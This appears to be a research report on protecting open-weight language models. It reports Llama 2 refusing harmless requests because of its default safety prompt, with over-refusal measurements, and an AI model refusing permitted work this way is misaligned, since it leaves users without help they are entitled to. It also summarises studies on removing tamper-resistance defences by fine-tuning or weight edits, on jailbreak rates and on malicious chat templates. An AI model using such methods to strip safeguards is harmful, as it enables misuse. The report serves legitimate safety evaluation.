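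The team tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with the WMDP questions used in the unlearning studies. Guessing on these questions would score 25%. The table compares the average scores of TAR and the unlearning method RMU after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
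| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Training with TAR reduced the model's conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

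### Models that break when misused

A different approach lets the misuser train the model but makes the result useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that makes a model lose general ability as it learns harmful material.

Training moves a model's weights against the gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. Suppose g_h is the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes the error on harmless ones by about

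−η × ‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_h, g_b).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If it is negative, the whole expression is positive, so each step that makes the model better at harmful tasks makes it worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as low as possible:

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_h, g_b).

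The L_unlearn term makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so someone trying to misuse it has to train it for longer and does more damage in the process. L_refuse trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. The developer sets α and β.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B. Before any tampering, the protected model averaged 50.8% on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well. In one experiment, they protected the model using seven categories of harmful content and then fine-tuned it on seven others.

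| Harmful fine-tuning | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Stronger fine-tuning ruined the model instead of making it harmful, but the weakest attack narrowly succeeded by the paper's definition. The paper counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%.

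Self-destruction also does little to deter misuse of open weights, because someone who ruins one copy can download another and try different settings. Wang and colleagues tested several attacks designed with SEAM in mind, but they leave open whether someone could train a model for one harmful task while deliberately preserving its other abilities. They also had too little computing power to test very large models.

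### The dispute over durability

According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier method, RepNoise, on the models that the methods' developers had published, and found that small changes to the tests could make both defences fail.

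They repeated three of the TAR team's attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. The most successful run of each attack raised the biology score above 60%, close to the original model's. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45%. RepNoise failed in a similar way. Its developers had found that a model trained with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. At two of three training settings, putting the examples in random order was enough to make the model from the worst of five runs about as harmful as an undefended one.

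One problem appeared without any tampering. The first published TAR model scored no better than guessing on the standard biology test, but it scored over 45% when the researchers used its normal chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also restored much of the lost ability by fine-tuning on unrelated data. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. Like many unlearning methods, the defences had therefore hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. TAR's apparent strength seems to have come partly from training runs that became unstable in their first few steps.

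Reporting an average over 28 attacks also made TAR look stronger, because a misuser needs only one attack that works. In biology, 20 of the 28 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The TAR team itself had found the defence less reliable against fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers borrow a practice from makers of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

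TAR still had some effect in other outside tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps of retraining were needed to restore the biology score of protected Llama 3.1 8B models. At four of five training speeds, this took 66 to 126 steps with TAR and 23 to 40 with RMU. At the slowest speed, the TAR model's score had reached only 30.7% after 510 steps, compared with 55.8% for the RMU model. But someone misusing the model can choose the speed, and 126 steps is far fewer than the TAR team first claimed.

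Casper and colleagues report that no such defence has been independently confirmed to withstand more than several hundred fine-tuning steps. They add that defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

TAR and SEAM both defend against fine-tuning, but someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to fine-tune it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then altered them without further training. On one set of harmful requests, the share that produced harmful answers rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. For an undefended model, it rose from 13% to 85%.

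Those figures count a request as answered if any of 96 attempts succeeded. When Kuo and colleagues allowed only one setting, chosen in advance on other questions, SEAM answered 58% of requests and TAR answered 6%. SEAM's penalty for harmful training gave little protection against someone who did no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activity with much less effort.

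### TamperBench

These disputes are hard to settle when each team chooses its own attacks, models and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, including TAR, published by the developers of those defences.

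The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two represent accidents, in which someone fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose, training either all the weights or a small add-on. Six are deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and the last disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. The team tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all, and kept the setting that made the model most harmful.

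The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, a test in which a judge model reads each reply to a harmful request. The judge assesses whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply was, and these assessments are combined into a score from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent reply scores low even if the model did not refuse. Nobody checks whether the advice would work, so a high score means only that the reply appears useful.

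A setting counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. A model that began at 45% could drop no lower than 40.5%. Without this limit, the search sometimes picked models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar effects, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84.

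The added defences made little difference. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal activity on harmful text distinct from that on harmless text, had a worst-case score of 0.87, against 0.88 for ordinary Llama 3 8B. TAR lowered the worst-case score to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the ordinary model. This was partly because the TAR model often didn't follow the requested answer format, but grading with a judge model to allow for this raised its score only to 24%.

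Hossain and colleagues also themselves trained seven defences into three models, using each method's published settings. None of the 21 resulting models resisted the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. TAR lowered the average harmfulness of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

Smaller trials suggest that a model's size doesn't protect it from tampering. After harmful fine-tuning of an add-on, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

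### Opposite effects of post-training

The benchmark also compared base models with the post-trained versions that most people use. Post-training, which includes any refusal training a model gets, seemed to make Qwen3 more resistant to tampering but made Llama 3 less resistant. The table shows average harmfulness after malicious tampering, as scored by a second StrongREJECT judge that the team used to check its results.

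| Family and size | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The parts of the score help explain the difference. After tampering, Qwen3's post-trained models refused more often than its base models and gave worse answers when they complied. Llama's base and post-trained models refused at similar rates, but the post-trained ones wrote more specific and convincing replies. Post-training had made them better at answering questions, and they kept this skill after they stopped refusing.

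The gaps are mostly small, and the worst-case scores differ less than the averages. Hossain and colleagues say only that Qwen3's post-training may have helped somewhat. Alibaba has not published the details of its safety training, so other labs can't tell what to copy.

### Whether a higher cost is worth having

A defence that fails against a determined expert may still stop other people. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, where the aim is to prevent accidents and casual misuse, from a security setting, where attackers are motivated. Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard which survives harmless fine-tuning is useful progress, as long as its developers claim no more than that.

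Some evidence supports this more modest benefit. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of ordinary Llama 3 8B to 0.35 on average, but raised the CRL version's only to 0.26. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Afterwards, the SEAM model still refused 98% of truly unsafe prompts, while the undefended model refused 90%.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, after tuning two defences to withstand it. One, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the base version of Llama 3 8B it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither defence helped much against the full-strength attack.

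Labs could therefore use these methods to protect ordinary developers from accidents, if the loss of general ability is small enough. The case for using them to deter casual misuse is weaker, because casual misusers don't have to tamper with a model themselves. Others already share thousands of models with the refusals removed.

For anyone who does the work themselves, computing power costs too little to be much of a deterrent. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest retraining run in *Deep Ignorance*, the main study of data filtering, cost about $200, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*.

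The essay also argues that tamper resistance has a ceiling. Nobody would pay more to undo a safeguard than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and the price of doing that keeps falling. It uses two rates of decline: 1.4 times a year from better hardware alone, and 4.2 times a year when better training methods are included. To keep the cost of removal above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard released today would need to cost

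- $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000 at the slower rate, or
- $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000 at the faster one.

The slower figure is more than 100 times the essay's estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. The faster rate is probably too pessimistic here, since it describes training a new model from scratch, and better training methods may not speed up retraining an existing model as much. But the skill required is also falling, because AI agents can help a misuser with the engineering.

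These estimates cover only small models and computing power. According to the essay, there were no known published measurements of how the cost of removal changes with model size. Experiments on data filtering in protein models suggest that this cost might rise faster than the number of parameters, in which case a safeguard could be a real obstacle in the largest models. The estimates also exclude the cost of finding suitable training data, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier that is.

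### Limits in theory

Many defences against fine-tuning work by slowing it down, and there are mathematical limits to how well this can work. The number of training steps depends partly on curvature, which describes how sharply the error bends as the weights change. High curvature forces a trainer to take smaller steps. For an idealised problem with no false low points, the best method of this general type is guaranteed to finish in about

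k = √(2Ld² / ε) − 1 steps,

where L is the maximum curvature, d the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and ε the error that the trainer will accept.

A defender can do little about d, because a pretrained model is already close to being good at most tasks. The remaining option is to raise L, the curvature. Training time grows with the square root of L, so making training ten times slower requires about a hundred times more curvature. Rosati and colleagues found a way to raise curvature almost without limit. Their method, SpecDef, changes selected weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output, so the model behaves as before but trains far more slowly. Applying SpecDef to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

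They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and that the added size grows only linearly. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training, including their own. They concluded that lasting protection against skilled attackers would have to work on a different principle.

### Missing knowledge as a separate case

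TamperBench tested models that refuse harmful requests, and Hossain and colleagues say it leaves open whether models that never learned the harmful material can resist tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data withstood far more retraining than models with defences added later, apparently because they still had to learn the subject.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge the explanation for that result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the amount of information a model holds about a subject does not determine how fast the model can learn that subject. Similarly, a Spanish speaker who knows no Portuguese may still pick it up quickly. As proof, they constructed a simple model that holds no information about the right answers but learns them in a single training step.

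The researchers also retested the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. Different sets of weights can give identical outputs but respond differently to training. The researchers rewrote the models' weights in this way and trained each version on weapons-related biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
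| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once they account for this effect. Their results show that counting steps is an unreliable measure of resistance, because an easy change that doesn't affect a model's behaviour can shift the count substantially.

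The evidence doesn't fully support the broader conclusion. A model can improve on its training questions by memorising the answers, so accuracy on other questions is a better test of regained knowledge. On those other questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although with only three runs of each, the gap could be due to chance. The experiment was also short, at 293 steps compared with up to 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, and the underlying theory applies most directly to a simpler training method than most people use. Filtering may still leave a model with more to learn, but a lab can't conclude that the learning will be slow just because the data was removed.

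### Newer defences

Recent proposals try to close particular gaps in earlier defenses. Kuo and colleagues simulated direct edits to the weights during training, a method that can be combined with TAR or SEAM. It reduced the success of the attacks they studied by 10% to 20%, so many of those attacks still work. Token Buncher uses self-destruction to defend against harmful reinforcement learning, which earlier methods had mostly ignored.

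*Gradient Immunity* (2026) inserts protective layers after a model's last ordinary layer. The paper assumes that nobody can remove these layers with negligible effort. To make removal harder, it suggests fusing them with neighbouring parts of the model, so that taking them out would require rebuilding or retraining. Outside testers would need to measure how much work that takes, given what happened to TAR and RepNoise.

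Better tests may help developers find such weaknesses sooner. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning, instead of only before and after, and combines the results into one measure of resistance. Casper and colleagues suggest training models against more kinds of tampering, and applying these methods for longer or during pretraining. They also acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what any defence added after pretraining can remove.

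## How much do the default chat template and system prompt decide?

A lab also publishes the default chat template and system prompt as small text files with the weights, and these shape what the model reads before it replies. Anyone who runs the model can edit them in minutes, so they mainly affect developers who keep the defaults.

### From messages to marked-up text

A language model reads a single stream of text and extends it. The chat template is a small program that turns a list of messages into that stream and adds markers to show who wrote each one.

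Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives an example with two messages. A system message tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, and a user then asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The template for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, produces a single text with these parts:

1. a marker that opens the system message
2. the pirate instruction
3. a marker that ends the message
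4. a marker that opens the user's message
5. the question about helicopters
6. the end marker again
7. a marker that opens the assistant's reply

The model continues from there, and the software displays the continuation as the model's answer. Without the last marker, the model might add to the user's question instead of answering it.

Labs use different chat markers, even for models built on the same base. Mistral's chat version of Mistral 7B puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr, also built on Mistral 7B, labels each speaker. Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

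Most templates use Jinja2, a programming language with conditions and loops. According to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*, the template Google ships with its Gemma model is about 250 lines long. Besides marking turns, a template can describe the tools a model may call, switch extended reasoning on or off, and insert a default system prompt if the developer hasn't written one.

### How serving software handles the defaults

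In a standard release on Hugging Face, the template is part of the settings for the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In a GGUF file, the usual format for compressed copies, it is a text entry stored with the weights. A lab can write a default system prompt into the template, put it in example code or recommend it in the documentation. A prompt in the template takes effect automatically, but a developer has to copy a recommended one.

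Serving programs handle the chat template differently. vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server* explains that vLLM reads the template from the tokenizer settings and lets the operator supply another. Without a template, every chat request to vLLM fails. llama.cpp runs the template stored in the GGUF file.

Ollama sometimes replaces a model's template with one of its own, according to the documentation for *ggufdoctor*, a free program that checks templates in GGUF files. When someone imports a file, Ollama counts the single-character edits that separate the file's template from each of 37 known ones. If the closest match is fewer than 100 edits away, Ollama instead uses one of 19 templates written by its own developers. Nine of the ten real templates in ggufdoctor's test set were not close enough to any known template to be replaced this way.

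Ollama can also fetch a model directly from Hugging Face, which then picks a template from a list of common ones, based on the template in the file. In May 2026, a user reported in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that this had gone wrong for a compressed copy of Gemma 4. The file still held the full template, but Ollama received a few generic lines with places for a system message, a user message and a reply. The user had started investigating because many models were behaving oddly. When this happens, the lab's default doesn't reach the model even though the repackager kept it.

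Developers can also change the format when they fine-tune. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies one model's template to another, for example from a Qwen model to a Llama model.

### gpt-oss and the harmony format

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a format called harmony and tells developers to use them only with that format, because they won't work correctly otherwise. Harmony labels each message by author and ranks the authors, so that the model follows system instructions over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. It also separates the model's output into channels, one for reasoning, one for most tool calls, and one for the answer meant for the user.

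These features depend on the software around the model. If the software omits the author labels, the model can't reliably distinguish a developer's rule from a user's request. If it ignores the channels, it may show users the raw reasoning, which OpenAI advises against because the reasoning can contain material the final answer would leave out. Tool calls can also fail if the software doesn't recognise them. OpenAI warns about the format as a whole and doesn't say how often each failure would occur.

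A strict format gives developers a strong reason to keep the lab's default, because departing from it can make the model visibly malfunction. The strictness can also lead them to repair the default. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a reworked version by outside developers, fixes crashes caused by empty message fields and adds checks for users who imitate the format's markers.

### Llama 2's default system prompt

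Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 with a default system prompt that told the model to be helpful "while being safe" and listed kinds of content to avoid. Users soon complained that the model refused harmless requests. The essay *Llama We Doing This Again?* called the claim of a 0.05% false refusal rate "clearly very false".

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, measured how often models refuse safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They gave 250 of these questions to the largest Llama 2 chat model, with and without its default prompt, and classified the answers by hand. They also tested Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which came without a safety prompt, with and without one that Mistral had written.

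| Model | Safety prompt | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A few sentences in the default system prompt accounted for well over half of Llama 2's full refusals. The rest came from the weights and persisted without the prompt. While Llama 2 refused too much, Mistral's model complied with even the most unsafe requests in the test when it had no added system prompt. Adding the prompt made it comply less often.

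After an early version of these results and other criticism, Meta stopped using the prompt by default. It said overly broad instructions to be cautious could cause false refusals, but kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment. Because the prompt was text, Meta could make this change without retraining the model, but the change could not affect developers who had already copied the prompt into their own products.

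Meta later used a system prompt for the opposite purpose, to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. It describes this *Suggested System Prompt* for Llama 4 as a starting point that developers should adapt.

### Safety prompts before and after fine-tuning

A default system prompt can also affect how well refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on grade-school maths problems, with and without Meta's safety prompt. They then ran each resulting model with and without the prompt.

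They tested every combination on 400 direct requests for harmful help. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Llama 2 trained on OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Where the safety prompt appeared | Llama 2, maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo, maths | Llama 2, OpenOrca |
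|---|---|---|---|
| Training and use | 18.08% | 27.00% | 21.50% |
| Training only | 6.83% | 36.25% | 18.50% |
| Use only | 1.08% | 4.50% | 2.50% |
| Neither | 11.00% | 22.75% | 36.25% |

Adding the prompt only after training gave the safest result in all three experiments and in a fourth with medical conversations. The maths model was slightly less accurate this way, solving 30.0% of test problems, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was used in both stages. The original model solved 20.3% without the prompt. The other combinations ranked differently across experiments, so the results don't show that using the prompt in both stages is always the worst choice.

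Lyu and colleagues suggest that if a model learns from harmless data to comply with harmful requests, it is most likely to comply when the prompt has the same format as in training. Adding a safety prompt that was absent from training changes that format. They acknowledge that they don't understand the mechanism well, and models trained with one safety prompt and used with another still became noticeably less safe.

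The turn markers also affect how often the model refuses. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 2.75% of the requests in its normal chat format, and to 11.75% and 16.25% in two plain-text formats that lacked the markers. A serving program that drops the template could therefore weaken refusals by accident.

Developers can also protect a model by mixing examples of refusals into the training data. With about 2,500 such examples, harmful answers to the direct requests fell almost to zero. The examples helped less with 100 requests written to look like maths problems. The model still answered 12% of these harmfully when the safety prompt appeared in both training and use, against 4% when it appeared only in use. Deliberate attacks were harder to stop. Adding the prompt after training cut the success rate of an automated method that searches for text to defeat refusals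 from 36.67% to 15.00%.

These results are a problem for a lab that writes a safety prompt into its template. Hugging Face advises developers to apply a model's template to their training data, so that the format matches the one the model was trained on. A developer who follows this advice would have the safety prompt in both training and use, and that combination gave 18.08% harmful answers in the maths experiment. The lab could leave the prompt out of the template and ask developers to add it when they serve the model, but some would forget. A template that inserts the prompt in use and omits it in training would avoid both problems, if fine-tuning software supported the distinction.

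### A template written for safety

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested whether a template could make a model safer. Their template removes role markers from the user's text and labels that text as untrusted. They tried it on seven open-weight models, each from a different family, with and without a system prompt about safety. Each model received 100 malicious prompts that people had used to get round refusals, and 100 harmless questions from a reading-comprehension test.

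| Setup | Malicious prompts refused, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 61% |
| Safety system prompt only | 67% |
| Safety template only | 69% |
| Both | 73% |

The study reports that the refusal rate rises by an average of 12.5% with both additions. This figure is in percentage points, because the individual results rise from 61.1% to 73.4%, or by 12.3 points. Relative to the original rate, the increase is about 20%.

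The benefit varied between models. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 29% to 46% with both the template and the system prompt, although the template alone had no effect. Llama 3.1 refused 56% of prompts with neither, 73% with the system prompt alone, 70% with the template alone and 63% with both. With 100 prompts per model, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The paper's text gives a refusal rate of 0% on the harmless questions for every model, but its table shows that gpt-oss-20b refused 1% of them when it had both additions. The harmless questions were also an easy test, because they were reading-comprehension questions, which rarely resemble dangerous requests. Llama 2's old prompt caused the most trouble with harmless questions that sounded harmful, and Fogel and colleagues did not test those. Their result shows that templates can increase refusals, but it is weak evidence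 that they do so without making models less helpful to honest users.

### How many copies keep the original template

Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates among them. Different models need different templates, so the 3,130 figure doesn't measure how many templates someone had altered.

The most direct measurement is ggufdoctor's survey, on 3 September 2026, of the 400 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, with at most two from any publisher. The survey ran the same test conversations through each copy's template and the original model's template and compared the resulting text, so it didn't count cosmetic edits to the code that leave the model's input unchanged.

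Of the 185 copies that could be compared with their originals, 26 (14.1%) produced a different prompt. Weighted by downloads, the share was 26.8%. Retention was therefore about 86% by repository and 73% by download.

Twenty of the 26 differed when a conversation involved tools, and four of those differed only in that case. Someone who tried one of these four in a chat without tools would notice nothing wrong, but an application that relied on tools would send the model a prompt that the model's makers didn't intend. One of the four was an official compressed release from Qwen, whose template differed from the one in Qwen's original model.

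The survey leaves out 215 repositories, more than half of its sample. Of these, 71 named no parent model, 59 named one that was no longer on Hugging Face, 23 had a parent that required accepting a licence agreement, and 21 had a parent without a template. Most of the rest were not chat models. Poorly documented copies may alter templates more often than well-documented ones, in which case 14.1% is too low. The survey also examined files rather than running systems, so it missed any substitution that serving software makes later.

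A repackaged model's template can differ from the lab's without being worse. Repackagers edit templates to work around software faults or add support for tools. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* offers a replacement for the official templates of three Qwen generations, meant to correct rendering errors and stalled agents. Some copies may also differ because the lab changed its template after they appeared. In *Update chat template*, for example, Meta accepted a change proposed by pcuenq that let users of a Llama 3.2 model add system prompts to conversations with images. Repackagers have to copy each such correction by hand. Unsloth did so on 24 July 2026 with an update to Gemma's official template, according to a file history from Palo Alto Networks.

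An altered template can also carry hidden instructions, so users should compare the template in a copy of a model with the lab's original. However, *Canary*, a 2026 audit of more than 130,000 templates, flagged only 24 as malicious.

All these figures concern templates. There seems to be no comparable survey of default system prompts, which developers have more reason to replace because most products need their own instructions. If a template inserts the lab's prompt only when the developer supplies none, a developer who adds even a one-line instruction about tone removes the lab's safety text, perhaps without ever knowing it was there.

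## Do licence terms change what downstream users do?

A lab publishes a licence with the weights. Anyone can delete the licence file, but deleting it does not cancel any legal duties the licence created. Whether the licence changes what users do depends on whether they read the terms and expect consequences for ignoring them. A hobbyist may do neither, while a large company usually has lawyers review the licence before its engineers build on the model.

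### The main kinds of licence

Permissive licences let anyone use, alter, share and sell a model. MIT requires people who pass on copies to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 has similar requirements and also requires people to mark any files they changed. It grants rights to relevant patents, but anyone who files a patent lawsuit over the licensed work loses those rights. Neither licence bans any use. DeepSeek uses MIT, and OpenAI uses Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss.

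Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid specific uses, such as surveillance and generating misinformation (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). One version, OpenRAIL-M, accompanied early releases of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It allows commercial use but requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to impose the same bans on the next recipient. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, though a lab cannot do this once someone has downloaded the weights.

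Some labs write their own licences, which usually combine a use policy with commercial terms. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires a company to get separate permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Other companies can use the model commercially, but they must display "Built with Llama" and put "Llama" at the start of the name of any derivative model they distribute.

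Meta introduced the Muse Model License with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model and ship it inside their own software without a fee. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the terms also cover derivatives and the model's output. Lambert considers it legally ambiguous whether a developer can safely train another model on that output.

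| Term | MIT and Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 licence | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | None | A list in the licence | A separate use policy | A use policy; no military or critical-infrastructure use |
| Size threshold | None | None | 700 million monthly users | $20 million in revenue over 12 months, for hosts |
| Naming | Keep existing notices | Keep existing notices | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
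| Derivatives | Keep the notices; new terms allowed | Pass on the use bans | Pass on the licence | Same terms apply |

Black Forest Labs goes further with FLUX.1 [dev], another image generator. Its licence allows only non-commercial use of the model and any derivatives unless the company grants separate permission, possibly for a fee.

A licence can also exclude a region. Llama 4's terms grant no rights in the multimodal models to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts. People in the EU may still use products that others built on those models, so a French company could buy a service that contains Llama 4 but could not build the same service itself.

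Most company licences end if the user breaks them. Llama's licence then requires the user to stop using the model and delete it, but Meta has no way to check a private machine.

Meta doesn't put commercial terms on every model. In August 2026 it released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Glimmer runs on a single consumer graphics card, so Meta could collect little hosting revenue from it. Muse Spark Open has 27 times as many parameters and will probably run mostly on commercial hosts, which can afford to pay.

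### How often the terms reach applications

In the largest audit of licence terms, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub. They started with the records of 1,627,519 models. They then searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, and analysed the code to confirm that it loaded the model rather than just naming it in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models.

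They then compared each model's licence with the licences in the repository that used it. Of the 362,424 links where the licences on both sides were known, 128,568 (35.5%) had a licence conflict. The table shows how often a repository kept the same category of licence as its model.

| Model's licence category | Repositories that kept it |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (derivatives must use the same terms) | 25.3% |
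| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning licences, often with use restrictions | 0.4% |

Machine-learning licences covered 19.0% of the models the researchers could classify but made up only 0.2% of the licences in the repositories. In 109,214 of the conflicts, a model had one of these licences and the application that used it had a permissive one. Anyone who read only the application's licence would not learn that the lab had banned certain uses.

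These figures probably overstate how many developers broke a licence. A program that loads a model by name often contains no weights and downloads them from Hugging Face when it runs. Its author can reasonably license the code under MIT, and anyone who runs it still gets the model from the lab's page, with the lab's terms. The researchers counted a conflict because many machine-learning licences require an application to include their terms, but whether that requirement covers code without weights depends on each licence's wording.

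The total depends heavily on this one pattern. Without it, the conflict rate would fall to

(128,568 − 109,214) / 362,424 = 5.3%.

Only 3.2% of the same links had conflicts under a European Commission compatibility table designed for ordinary software licences. The audit also relies on licence labels, which uploaders sometimes get wrong.

Developers appear to drop licence terms mostly through inattention. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicting repositories, so most developers could have complied without changing models. Laufer and colleagues found that fine-tuned models on Hugging Face also often had more permissive licences than their parent models, in many cases against the parents' terms.

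Permissive licences have few terms, but the 2026 audit found that uploaders and developers often leave out even those. Jewitt and colleagues examined chains in which a dataset, a model trained on it and an application all had permissive labels, covering 4,077 models and 16,408 applications.

Only 4.2% of the models came with the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. The rest had a label such as "MIT" on their Hugging Face page, without the documents the licence requires people to pass on. When a model had both, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. The same developers were much more careful with their own code, and 74.2% of the applications included a licence text and copyright notice for it.

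Jewitt and colleagues warn that using a model without these documents may fall outside the licence, leaving the user with no permission. But a lab that labelled its model "MIT" would probably have trouble persuading a court that someone who relied on the label was infringing. The missing documents are a more practical problem for labs that want their terms to stay with the model, because a downstream developer can't preserve a file that the uploader never supplied.

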